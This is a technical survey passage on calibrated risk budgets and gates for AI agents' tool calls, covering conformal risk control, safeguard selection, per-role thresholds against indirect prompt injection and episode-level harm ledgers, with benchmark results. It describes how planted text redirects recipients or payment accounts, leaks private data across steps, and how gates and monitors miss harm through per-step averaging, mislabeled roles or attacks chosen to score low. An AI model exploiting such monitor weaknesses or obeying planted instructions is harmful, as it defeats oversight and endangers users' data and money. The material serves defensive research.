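CASEL had a severe error in less than half as many runs as the rule that ranks actions by uncertainty alone. The plain product score did slightly better than CASEL on harm, so the main benefit of the formula for J(m) is fewer approvals. Compared with the product score, CASEL required about 0.78 fewer approvals per run but had a severe error in 1.2 more runs per 100, or one additional such run for every 65 approvals avoided.

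Ranking by consequence alone led to the fewest severe errors. It sent 13.8% of actions for approval, nearly the same as the share of irreversible actions, so it came close to asking about every irreversible action. An owner could apply a rule that does so without estimating error probabilities. How often the agent asks would then depend on how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls, about half of them in software engineering, and Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, the agent would ask once in every 125 calls, but an agent that mostly sends email would ask far more often.

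The verification-only version was meant to test how much matching safeguards to reversibility helps, but it also removed the sandbox and human approval, the two strongest safeguards. Verifying every action used about twice the compute and gave almost the same severe-error rate, 15.47%. The result therefore shows that CASEL needs strong safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about how CASEL should choose among them.

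The harm budget limited the sum of p × c over the unchecked actions in a run. Once a run had used up its budget, CASEL applied safeguards even to low-risk actions, which left less compute for actions where a check would have prevented more harm.

CASEL also depends on good estimates of severity. When Zhang and colleagues halved every estimate of c, the share of runs with a severe error rose from 7.02% to 18.8%. Halving every estimate of p raised it to 16.6%. Both changes halve p × c and so give the same J(m). The difference between the two results probably arises because the simulator allows approval only when the estimated consequence is at least 0.55. Halved consequences can't exceed 0.5, so approval is never allowed.

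For the three calls in the earlier example, halving c sends both the edit and the payment to verification, which raises the expected harm from the payment from 0.0072 to 0.0756. An operator could correct a uniform error of this kind by lowering λ, μ and the approval cut-off, but no such adjustment would correct an error that affects only some tools.

When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every safeguard, severe errors under CASEL rose to 21.0% of runs, compared with 24.3% for ranking by uncertainty. CASEL had a lower rate of severe errors than that rule in all three tests and stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the product score's rate. The order of the rules is therefore more reliable than the absolute rates of harm.

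Zhang and colleagues also tested clarifying questions. In this test, 10% of actions lacked information about what the user wanted, which verification and sandboxing can't supply. They assumed that approval removes half of the resulting errors and a clarifying question removes 95%. With clarifying questions, CASEL made severe errors in 8.4% of runs, compared with 16.4% for the product score with the same amount of computing. CASEL asked these questions before 9.8% of actions, and 94% of its questions were about actions that lacked information.

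### A certified limit on unchecked calls

None of the results in the table uses a certified threshold. In that comparison, CASEL could run any call directly if doing so had the lowest J(m). Zhang and colleagues also propose a version that runs a call directly only if p × c is at or below a threshold τ. This rule limits selective risk, which is the average harm-weighted loss over only the calls that run directly.

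The operator fixes K candidate thresholds in advance and accepts those for which

R̂(τ) + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n_τ)) ≤ α

Here n_τ is the number of calibration calls that would run directly, and R̂(τ) is their average loss. The square root is the Hoeffding margin, with a Bonferroni correction for the K thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold has a selective risk of at most α.

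The margin is valid only for independent records. Actions in one run share a task and often the same misunderstanding, so 20 of them can carry much less information than 20 actions from different runs. Suppose an operator takes all 20 actions from each of 2,000 runs and, in the extreme case, the actions within each run all succeed or fail together. With 20 thresholds, δ = 0.1 and about 62% of calls running directly, the formula gives a margin of 0.010 for 40,000 records. But the data contain only 2,000 independent records, so the margin should be 0.046. Zhang and colleagues therefore take one random action from each of 40,000 runs. If runs differed in length, this would give too little weight to actions from long runs, because each run would count equally.

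The calibration must also cover the calls that the finished system runs. Suppose half of the calls below the threshold have an average loss of 0 and the other half 0.01, for an overall average of 0.005. If CASEL sends the harmless half for verification, the average among the calls that run directly rises to 0.01. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to the calls that remain after CASEL has chosen every safeguard.

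With a budget of 0.015, the rule accepted CASEL without any threshold. It ran 69.1% of calls directly, with a true selective risk of 0.0048. At 0.014, the threshold lowered the share to 62.3% and the risk to 0.0035. At smaller budgets, the margin of about 0.010 prevented the rule from accepting anything, so the strictest budget that passed was four times the true risk. With 160,000 records, the margin was half as large, and the threshold took effect at a budget of 0.009.

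As with the office agent, the Hoeffding-Bentkus test would give much tighter bounds. If the average calibration loss equaled the true risk, the test could certify the same two policies at budgets of about 0.006 and 0.005 with the original 40,000 records.

The limit excludes harm from calls that go wrong despite a safeguard. Without a threshold, CASEL's average harm per run is 0.123, of which unchecked calls account for about 0.066. The rest, nearly half, comes from calls that a safeguard let through.

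### How far raters agree on severity

The certificate is only as reliable as the severity labels in the calibration data. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the work most similar to setting c_base. It used three language models to rate 6,108 tools on a five-level risk scale, based only on each tool's name and description. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.856 for a collection with standardized descriptions and 0.523 for a more varied one.

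A human researcher then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the final labels. The researcher's rating matched the label for 60.0% of the tools and was within one level of it for 77.3%. The other 22.7% differed by at least two levels, and most of these were tools with unclear access to personal, financial or health data, which the researcher rated as riskier.

Agreement was higher when raters saw what an agent had done and had explicit criteria. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) defined seven severity levels by whether an action was reversible, affected other people or gave someone new access. Three language models used these levels to grade records of 188 agent runs, with an alpha of 0.91. However, agreement doesn't guarantee that the grades are right. The highest level was for chains of increasingly harmful actions, such as sending out a file and then deleting it, and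 all three models graded every such chain two levels too low.

Human raters can also be consistent. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), trained experts with detailed guidelines marked each step of a task as harmful or not, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 on a scale similar to alpha. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), people scored the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 91.5% of comparisons and were within one point in 91.7%, so almost all disagreements were by at least two points.

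People agreed less on whether an agent should ask than on how bad an error would be. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students read 156 scenarios and decided whether the agent should act, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. Their alpha was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 when the choice was between acting and any other response. The studies used different tasks and raters, but the results give some reason to ask people how bad an error would be and calculate the decision from their answers, instead of asking them to make the decision.

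### Turning ratings into weights

Most of these scales only rank actions, but a weighted loss must specify how many times worse one error is than another. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on websites as safe, low risk or high risk. Sending an email and deleting an account are both high risk on this scale. Claude's risk scores in Anthropic's study run from 1 to 10, but Anthropic describes them as more meaningful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

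The spacing between levels can matter as much as their order. With the office agent's weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and a budget of 0.01, conformal risk control set the threshold at 0.4, and the agent asked for help 199 times. With equally spaced weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which keep the same order, the threshold fell to 0.1 and the agent asked 599 times.

If the owner sets a weight too low, the actual harm can exceed the budget. For example, if payments get a weight of 0.5 when the right value is 1, the losses at a threshold of 0.5 appear to total 8.6, within the limit of 9. With the right weight, they total 13.1, or 0.0131 per request. The guarantee still holds, but only for the loss as the owner defined it.

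When raters disagree, the owner can use the highest weight that any of them gave each action. A limit on the resulting loss also holds under each rater's own weights, because no rater's weights can produce a larger loss. However, this choice makes the agent ask for help more often.

Reversibility labels are uncertain too, and a wrong one can make CASEL choose a safeguard that doesn't work. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-class scale. They call an action exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were in a less reversible class, and six were in a more reversible one. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat these results as a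 measure of accuracy or of independent agreement. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could restore the earlier state.

Even a correct reversibility label can become outdated. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left the conflict unresolved when the edits overlapped.

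## Separate budgets for the dangerous parts of a tool call

CASEL gives each tool call a single severity, but some parts of a call can do much more harm than others. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a webpage and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a page, email or file that the agent will read. A rule for the whole call must either block the harmless summary or let planted text redirect the email.

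Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, records where each value in a tool call came from and blocks the call if a source isn't trusted enough for how the value will be used. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaces this fixed rule with calibrated thresholds. Its method, role-stratified conformal risk control, sets a separate risk budget for each kind of value.

### A threshold for each role

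A tool call consists of an operation, such as sending an email, and a set of fields, such as the recipient and the body. Rahman and colleagues sort the fields into six roles, based on those in PACT:

- target: where the action goes, such as a recipient, account or web address
- command: code or a query that the tool will run
- credential: a password or other secret
- content: the text that the call carries
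- selector: which object the call applies to
- control: settings that change how the tool behaves

Untrusted text may shape the content, but it should not set a target, a command or a credential.

Before a call runs, a detector scores each field by how closely its value resembles the untrusted text, minus how closely it resembles the user's request, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. If hidden text in an email replaces the account on an invoice, the new account resembles the email and not the request, so its score is high. A field keeps its value if its score is at or below the threshold for its role. If the score is higher, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise rejects the call or asks a person. This lets the system correct a recipient without discarding the email.

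A field counts as violated if untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent. The loss is 1 if the system allows a violated field and 0 otherwise. Each role has its own budget, and ordinary conformal risk control sets the role's threshold using only that role's calibration fields. If those fields and the role's next field are exchangeable, the expected share of the role's fields that are both violated and allowed stays within its budget. Calibrating each group separately is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe its guarantee of coverage in every group.

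Rahman and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper confidence limit on each role's violation rate and divides δ among the roles. If the fields within each role are independent, all roles are within their budgets simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

### What an overall budget allows in a rare role

Suppose a role makes up a share π of all fields, and V is its violation rate, meaning the share of its fields that are violated and allowed. The role adds π × V to the overall violation rate, and no other role can add less than zero. If the overall rate is at most α, then π × V is at most α too, so

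V ≤ α / π

The overall budget α alone gives no tighter limit, because every violation could fall in that role. For example, a 1% budget allows 100 violations in 10,000 fields. If the role makes up 2% of fields, all 100 could be among its 200 fields, so its limit is 50%.

Targets made up about 12% of the fields in Rahman and colleagues' data, so an overall budget of 1% would allow violations in about 8% of targets if they all fell there. Violations did concentrate in targets when the team gave GPT-4o-mini a single budget of 10% on InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked target field. If a category is rarer than the budget, every case in it could fail without exceeding the budget. For example, Anthropic classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, and all of them could go wrong under a 1% budget.

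Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved the same relation for miscoverage. Limiting the overall rate to 0.5% guarantees at most 5% miscoverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method that must protect every possible group of that size can do much better. Separate budgets avoid this difficulty because the owner chooses a few groups in advance.

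Any rule that uses only the average loss of each call has this problem, however it chooses the threshold. Two collections of calls can have the same detector scores and the same average losses, even if every violation is in the email body in the first and in the recipient in the second. The rule will choose the same threshold for both. To protect recipients in the second collection, it must therefore also apply the stricter budget of α × π to the first, which has no recipient violations.

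### Weights allow trades that separate budgets forbid

Under a weighted loss, reducing one kind of harm can allow more of another, as the office agent shows. With a budget of 0.01 and 999 calibration requests, the weighted rule chose a threshold of 0.4, at which the agent made six wrong payments. Suppose a new model makes no wrong drafts or emails but handles payments exactly as before. The total loss at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 13.1 to 9, which is within the limit, so the rule raises the threshold to 0.5 and wrong payments increase from six to nine.

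Suppose the owner instead treats each kind of request as a role. Of the 999 requests, 700 are for drafts, 200 for emails and 99 for payments.

| Kind of request | Budget | Errors the rule allows | Threshold | Errors at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 20% | 139 | 0.5 | 110 |
| Emails | 10% | 19 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Payments | 1% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The total weighted loss is 2.3, compared with 8.8 under the single threshold. A better drafting model would leave the payment threshold at 0.1.

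A heavy enough weight can also protect a rare role. For example, recipients might make up 2% of fields, with each violated recipient adding 50 to the total loss and any other violation adding 1. Keeping the average loss per field at or below 0.01 then keeps the recipients' violation rate at or below 1%. But violated email bodies use up part of the same budget, so the agent has to be stricter about harmless fields than the owner wants.

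Rahman and colleagues tried four losses with a single threshold for all roles, including one weighted by risk and one by the inverse of each role's share. Each exceeded the 1% budget for targets on at least one of six models, and their worst rates ranged from 3.2% to 21.2%. Separate thresholds kept the rate at or below 0.3%. Inverse weights applied to single fields, as in the example above, should hold the average to 1%, so the inverse-weighted loss probably exceeded the budget because of how it combined the fields of a call. The detector in these tests had access to the attacker's text, which a real system wouldn't have.

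In a related argument about training models, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone can check a stated limit and see when it is relaxed. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as much, they argue, but can pass for routine tuning. In conformal risk control, the stated limit on a weighted loss applies only to the total. Ramirez and colleagues still consider weights suitable for soft preferences. For the office agent, that suggests weighing drafts against emails and giving payments their own budget. The owner could also use weights within the payment budget, so that a wrong payment of $20,000 counts more than one of $50.

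Several budgets can also apply to the same output. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) passes a language model's answer through filters in order of priority, such as one for unsafe text and then one for uncertainty. The first filter whose score exceeds its threshold determines the response, such as a refusal or a warning. Each budget limits the average loss from one kind of response, and the method guarantees all these limits with a finite calibration set. An owner could use it to limit blocked actions and help requests separately.

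### How many cases each role needs

The floor on α now applies to each role, so a 1% budget requires at least 99 calibration fields in that role. If the role makes up 2% of fields, the owner needs about 4,950 randomly chosen fields to find 99 of them. Protecting the role through an overall limit of 0.02% would take 4,999, so separate budgets alone save almost no data. But they let the owner collect extra examples of the rare role, because the guarantee requires exchangeability only within the role. The other roles also don't have to meet the 0.02% limit.

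Credentials were too rare to have their own budget. Rahman and colleagues had between 0 and 22 credential fields for calibration, depending on the model and the split of the data. The smallest usable budget averaged 6.7% for the model with the most credential fields and 63.6% for the model with the fewest. They therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% budget possible for the group. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the pooled average. If credentials make up 5% of the pool, their own violation rate could be as high as 20% within the 1% budget.

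The same problem can arise within a role. Payment accounts and email recipients are both targets. If accounts make up a tenth of targets, a 1% budget for the role allows violations in 10% of accounts. An owner can give accounts a separate role, but then has to collect enough cases for it.

A role that barely meets the minimum also gets an unreliable threshold. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns of high variance when groups have few calibration cases. In the earlier example with 999 cases and a 1% budget, the true risk exceeded about 1.6% for one calibration set in 20. With only 99 payments, that 1.6% would rise to 3% under the same assumptions. The stricter version prevents this but needs more data. If three roles share δ = 0.05 equally, each needs at least 408 cases to certify a 1% budget, even if none of them is a violation.

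Small groups can also make the method too cautious. Under the formula in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), average coverage for a 90% target can be as high as 93.0% in a group of 32 cases, but no higher than 90.3% in a group of 355.

### Fewer successful attacks, fewer completed tasks

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Most runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers banking, office work, Slack and travel. The next table gives averages over the six models. An attack succeeds if it changes at least one high-risk field.

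| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if the system rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Fixed threshold inspired by PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| One calibrated budget for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Separate calibrated budgets | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Separate budgets stopped every attack in this comparison but also prevented many tasks from succeeding. The fixed threshold, a simplified stand-in for PACT, let a few attacks through but kept the agent much more useful. In Fan and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the full PACT system blocked all attacks on the three strongest of five models and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Rahman and colleagues didn't rerun the agents after an intervention, so they couldn't measure whether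 an agent would recover by trying something else.

The thresholds may be stricter than necessary. With a 2% budget and 145 to 531 target fields for calibration, the rule allows one to nine violations. It normally uses most of its budget, yet the measured violation rate was 0.0% for five models and 0.2% for the sixth. Many tied scores could explain this, because the rule would then have to exclude a whole block of fields to avoid a few violations. The system blocked or changed 8.4% to 26.1% of harmless fields, depending on the model.

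### New attacks and budgets exceeded

The next table shows how the method performed under changed conditions with a 2% budget for targets. The percentages in the last three rows are violation rates.

| Test | Fixed threshold inspired by PACT | Separate calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks or models, eight conditions | Within budget in 61% of tests | Within budget in all tests |
| New sets of tools, 24 conditions | Within budget in 14 | Within budget in all 24 |
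| Attacker chooses the attack with the lowest detector score | 3.6% to 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Detector becomes noisier in nine stages | Rises from 1.7% to 5.7% | 0.1% to 0.5%, with recalibration at each stage |
| Attacks that the detector barely recognizes | 4.8% on average, 60% at worst | 0.04%, after recalibration |

The calibration data for the first three rows didn't include the new conditions, so the low rates were measured but aren't guaranteed. In the last row, the detector was poor, and the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields to stay within the budget.

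Separating the roles contributed more to these results than the conformal rule did. When Rahman and colleagues kept the original thresholds, both the conformal version and a fixed cut-off for each role stayed within budget in all eight conditions of the first row. When they recalibrated on data from the new conditions, the conformal rule did better. It met the budget in 97.5% of tests, compared with 89.4% for fixed cut-offs, and its average worst violation rate was 0.8% instead of 2.9%.

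The method exceeded its budget when fields were labeled with the wrong roles. The violation rate for targets was 1.9% with 10% of the role labels wrong and 4.5% with 30% wrong. This matters in practice because Fan and colleagues' automatic labeling chose the right role only 87.1% of the time on 20 real tools.

The budget also depends on how common attacks are. In Rahman and colleagues' data, attacks affected an average of 91% of the target fields. In an office where they affect one recipient in 1,000, the violation rate would stay below 1% even if every attack succeeded, because the average would mostly cover recipients that weren't attacked. Rahman and colleagues address this by calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks become.

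Even that guarantee covers only the values in the fields. Planted text could still make the agent choose the wrong tool, skip a necessary action or put confidential information in the body of an email to the right person.

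## Counting harm over a whole episode

Some harms take several tool calls, so checking each call or field separately can miss them. Suppose an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the organization. Each action could be part of ordinary work, but together they leak the field. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a paper on the safety of multi-turn agents, cites earlier studies in which failures arose from sequences of actions rather than a single step.

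Yu and colleagues use the certificate example to introduce the Conformal Agent Risk Budget (CARB), which applies conformal risk control to complete episodes. CARB measures the harm that the agent does before the system stops it, whereas KnowNo and RCIP, which also calibrate on episodes, record whether the right action was missing.

### The stopped run and the harm ledger

A scorer scores each proposed action from 0 to 1. The first time a score exceeds the threshold τ, the system stops the agent before it acts and hands control to a person or a sandbox. The actions taken before that point form the stopped run.

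A harm ledger is a list of kinds of harm, fixed in advance, such as private data leaving the organization or an unauthorized payment. Once a kind of harm occurs in a run, its entry stays marked. The loss depends on which entries are marked. It ranges from 0 to 1, starts at 0, and never falls during the run. In the main version, the loss is 1 if any entry is marked and 0 otherwise.

The next table applies the published scoring weights to the certificate example, assuming that the email tool counts only as an external action.

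| Proposed action | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the certificate | 0.05 for any action, 0.09 for reading private data | 0.14 |
| Copy a field into a note | 0.05 for any action, 0.10 for private data earlier in the run | 0.15 |
| Email the note outside | 0.05 and 0.10 as above, 0.25 for an external action, 0.07 for a risky type of action, 0.52 for a link back to private data | 0.99 |

At any threshold τ below 0.99, the system stops the agent before the email, and the loss is 0. At 0.99 or above, the agent sends the email and the loss is 1. Each proposal has the same score at every threshold, so raising τ can lengthen the run but never shorten it. The longer run includes all the harm in the shorter one, so the loss never falls as τ rises, which conformal risk control requires.

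### Calibration by replay

The owner first records n episodes in which the agent runs without a gate. For each candidate threshold, a program reads each log up to the first proposal the gate would reject, then takes the loss from the ledger, without rerunning the agent. CARB applies the usual conformal risk control rule to these losses. With 492 episodes and a budget of 5%, harm may occur before the gate stops the episode in at most 23 of them. The guarantee requires only that whole episodes are exchangeable, so steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way.

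Replay matches live use only if the gate has no effect on the agent before it stops the run. The gate must also see the same information in both settings, and the agent and its environment must behave as they did in the log. A gate that warns the agent, edits its instructions or lets it retry breaks the first condition, because the agent may then take actions that aren't in the log.

This limits how the office agent can use the method. If the agent asks whether to send an email and then continues with the person's answer, the log covers only the steps before the question, so the owner would have to record new episodes that include such exchanges. The owner also needs a test environment, because an agent without a gate would actually make its wrong payments.

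### One harmful action in 100 steps

An agent that takes one harmful step in every 100-step episode has a harm rate of 1% per step and 100% per episode, so it would meet a 1% budget per step. Yu and colleagues prove that an agent can meet any per-step budget and still cause harm in every episode, as long as episodes are long enough. *CORA* averages its loss over proposed actions, so a long run of harmless actions can lower the average in the same way.

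An owner could try to make up for this with a smaller budget per step. To limit harm to 5% of 100-step episodes, whatever the pattern of harmful steps, the budget per step has to be 0.05%. Conformal risk control then needs at least 1,999 calibration cases, each from a different episode. Calibrating on whole episodes with a 5% budget needs only 19.

However, the episode rate depends on how the owner divides the work into episodes. If a day of 100 requests is one episode, a 5% budget allows harm on one day in 20. If each request is its own episode, the same budget allows harm on an average of five requests a day.

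### What the scorer has to see

A gate whose only input is the proposed email can't distinguish a leak from a harmless message that looks the same. Suppose a quarter of episodes end in such a leak and the rest in a harmless email with the same scores. With a 5% budget, at most a fifth of the leaks may go out. The gate treats both kinds alike, so it also has to stop at least 80% of the harmless emails.

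Showing the scorer the whole history creates the opposite problem. If the agent reads the certificate and then emails an unrelated public document, the weights give the email a score of 0.63, compared with 0.37 if the scorer isn't shown the certificate.

G-CARB, the graph-based version of CARB, selects which records the scorer receives. It links an earlier record to a later action if they share an identifier, or if the action lists the record as an input or reuses its exact text. When a chain of links connects private data to an outgoing action, the scorer receives only the records on that chain. Otherwise it receives the proposal and the records that lead to it. The ledger still covers every executed action, so omitting a record from the scorer's input can make the score worse but doesn't remove any harm from the calibration.

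### The AgentDojo test

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo with two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they recorded 984 episodes without a gate. The ledger marked a harm when the agent read a planted instruction and then carried it out, or when it sent out a planted marker that stood for private data. This happened in 130 episodes with Qwen2.5 and 221 with Qwen3. They then randomly split each model's episodes 200 times, each time using 492 for calibration and 492 for testing.

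Their baseline calibrated a step rate, equal to 1 divided by the number of executed actions if the episode included harm and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Budget per step | Measured harm per step | Measured harm per episode | Harm per episode with no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

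The step rate stayed within budget in all four cases, but in three of them the agent did as much harm as with no guard. The ratio of the two rates implies that harmful episodes had only about five actions, so averaging over steps would dilute the harm far more in 100-step episodes. The baseline used only the current proposal, unlike the methods that used the ledger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting harm per step. But the step rates without a guard were already below 5%, which suggests that counting per step was the main cause.

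Every method that calibrated the ledger loss kept average harm per episode within budget, although the guarantee allows individual test sets to exceed it. G-CARB did better than showing the scorer the whole history. With Qwen2.5 and a 5% budget, it completed 10.2 percentage points more tasks without a handover, and the scorer read less than half as many records.

Randomly selecting the same number of records did about as well, so the graph itself doesn't explain this gain. With a 5% budget, average harm was the same to the reported precision for 20 random selections, and the share of episodes stopped differed from G-CARB's by at most 0.3 points. The scorer adds weight for any private data or planted instructions in its input, even when these have no link to the proposal. Leaving out records at random therefore lowers many scores that were too high. The table gives the results for random selection.

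| Budget | Qwen2.5: harm | Qwen2.5: stopped | Qwen2.5: tasks completed | Qwen3: harm | Qwen3: stopped | Qwen3: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 43.6% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

Strict budgets stopped almost every episode. With Qwen3 and a 5% budget, G-CARB's median threshold was 0.25. Under the published weights, every external, financial or irreversible action scores at least 0.36, whatever came before it, so the gate blocked all of them. With Qwen2.5 at the same budget, the random selection prevented harm in about 98 of every 1,000 episodes but completed 268 fewer tasks. Losing nearly three tasks for each harmful episode prevented may be worthwhile when the harm is a wrong payment, but not when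 it is minor.

In a small live test with Qwen2.5, the gate stopped 22 of 48 episodes with a planted attack (46%) and 7 of 16 without one (44%). The gate shouldn't stop every attacked episode, because an agent can ignore an attack, but stopping ordinary episodes almost as often suggests that the scorer discriminates poorly.

The graph did help in episodes built to test it. One set had 80 leaks and 240 similar episodes without a leak, such as ones where the agent read private data but sent only a public document. With a 10% budget, every method stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, whereas showing the whole history stopped a third of them and a random selection stopped two thirds. When the researchers removed the identifiers and reworded the text, G-CARB missed every leak because it had no exact match to follow.

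### Severity, repair and the quality of the labels

The ledger's definition allows graded losses, although the experiments used only yes-or-no ones. The office agent's owner could set the loss to the highest severity weight of any harm so far. The limits from the earlier example, with 999 cases and a budget of 0.01, would then apply to episodes instead of single errors. They would allow nine episodes with a wrong payment, or 90 in which the worst error was a wrong email.

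Neither version counts repeated errors, so an episode with ten wrong emails counts the same as one with a single wrong email. The owner could instead add up the weights of all errors and cap the total at 1. This goes beyond the published definition, which marks each kind of harm only once, but the proof still works because the total never falls during a run.

Repairing a harm later does not reduce the loss. If the agent pays the wrong account and then recovers the money, the loss remains 1. If recovery reduced the loss to 0, the loss would no longer be monotone in the threshold. The gate might stop the agent between the payment and the recovery at one threshold, for a loss of 1, but let it complete the recovery at a higher threshold, for a loss of 0. The owner would then need learn-then-test instead of conformal risk control.

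The guarantee also covers only the harm that the ledger records. The ledger's automatic rules check for exact copies of the planted markers, so they can miss private data that the agent has paraphrased. Yu and colleagues did not have the labels independently audited. They also rewrote the markers in 27 of the Qwen2.5 logs and didn't measure how this affected the results.

Human labels for whole episodes wouldn't be enough to replace these rules, because CARB also needs the step at which the harm occurred. A gate that stops the agent one step earlier prevents the harm. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of complete agent runs with a full human audit, labels each run safe or unsafe but doesn't label the steps.

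### Spending a budget during the run

CARB calibrates one threshold from recorded harm and applies it throughout every episode. A system could instead keep a running total of estimated harm during each episode. Zhang and colleagues tried this in CASEL's harm budget, but their estimates were too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a similar budget for agents that create other agents. The new agents can explore freely in a sandbox. Before any of them takes an irreversible action, the system deducts an upper bound on that action's chance of catastrophe from a budget shared by the whole episode. With a 5% budget, the agents can take five irreversible actions with an upper bound of 1% each. If every bound is valid, the chance of any catastrophe in the episode is at most 5%, even if the actions depend on each other.

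The limits must remain valid after the system selects which actions to take. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of catastrophe. A monitor that reports 1% for every action is right on average. But if the agents mostly request approval for difficult cases, all five approved actions could come from the riskier half. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 9.6% if the actions were independent. Wang tested the idea only on synthetic models, so the tests don't show whether a real monitor could supply valid limits. CARB avoids this requirement because it uses the harm recorded in past episodes, which already includes any effect of how the agent selects its actions.

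### Judging a run after it finishes

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also treat the whole run as one case, but their loss depends on whether the system accepts the completed run. Each step, such as retrieving a document or calling a tool, has a risk score Sⱼ. The score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T)

where T is the number of steps. Five steps with a score of 0.05 give a run score of 0.23, and 50 such steps give 0.92, so long runs tend to look risky even when every step looks safe. The system accepts a run if S is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by retrieving again, declining to answer or asking a person. The loss combines the failures that an audit finds in the steps, using the same formula, and is 0 if the system doesn't accept the run.

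This loss suits an agent that looks things up and then answers, because a rejected answer does no harm. It is unsuitable for an agent that has already acted. If the system rejects the certificate run after the email has gone out, ToolChain-CRC counts no loss, whereas CARB counts the leak.

Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run early. The alarm tracks a number that starts at 1 and grows when the losses exceed the budget by more than chance would explain. With δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the number reaches 20. If the agent's risk is acceptable, the chance that the alarm ever goes off falsely is at most 5%. The theorem doesn't limit missed failures, so an alarm that never went off would also satisfy it. None of the experiments measures the alarm's effect separately.

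The method can also choose a threshold below the highest one that passes. It adds a penalty for each intervention to the measured risk and picks the passing threshold with the lowest total. The guarantee still holds because lowering the threshold never increases the loss. This rule could have helped CORA, which accepted six more harmful actions to avoid ten checks. With a penalty on checks, CORA would make that trade only if the penalty for a check were more than 0.6 times the loss from a harmful action.

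The experiments compared calibration on the whole run with calibration on the final answer alone, using a target of 8%. In a question-answering test, the final-answer rule accepted failed runs in 12.2% of cases and intervened in 58.8%. A basic whole-run rule accepted them in 1.0% and intervened in 55.0%. This is good evidence for including the earlier steps, since the whole-run rule accepted fewer failed runs without intervening more often.

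The results were weaker in a harder test, where an agent without a language model retrieved passages and used a counting tool. The second half of the test had more distracting passages and more tasks that needed the tool. In that half, the basic whole-run rule missed the target, with accepted failures in 22.9% of runs. The full method, which also adjusts for changed conditions, reduced this to 5.5% but intervened in 86.4% of runs. By the definition of the loss, about 40% of the 13.6% it accepted had failed. Accepting a random 8% of runs would also have met the target.

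## What a limit on average loss says about severe harm

A risk budget limits the average loss over requests, fields or whole episodes, and very different agents can have the same average. Suppose one office agent makes an error as minor as a wrong draft on every request, with a loss of 0.01 each time. Another handles 99 out of 100 requests perfectly but sends an irreversible payment to the wrong account on the remaining one, with a loss of 1. Both have an expected loss of 0.01, so both meet a budget of 0.01.

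### The highest frequency a budget allows

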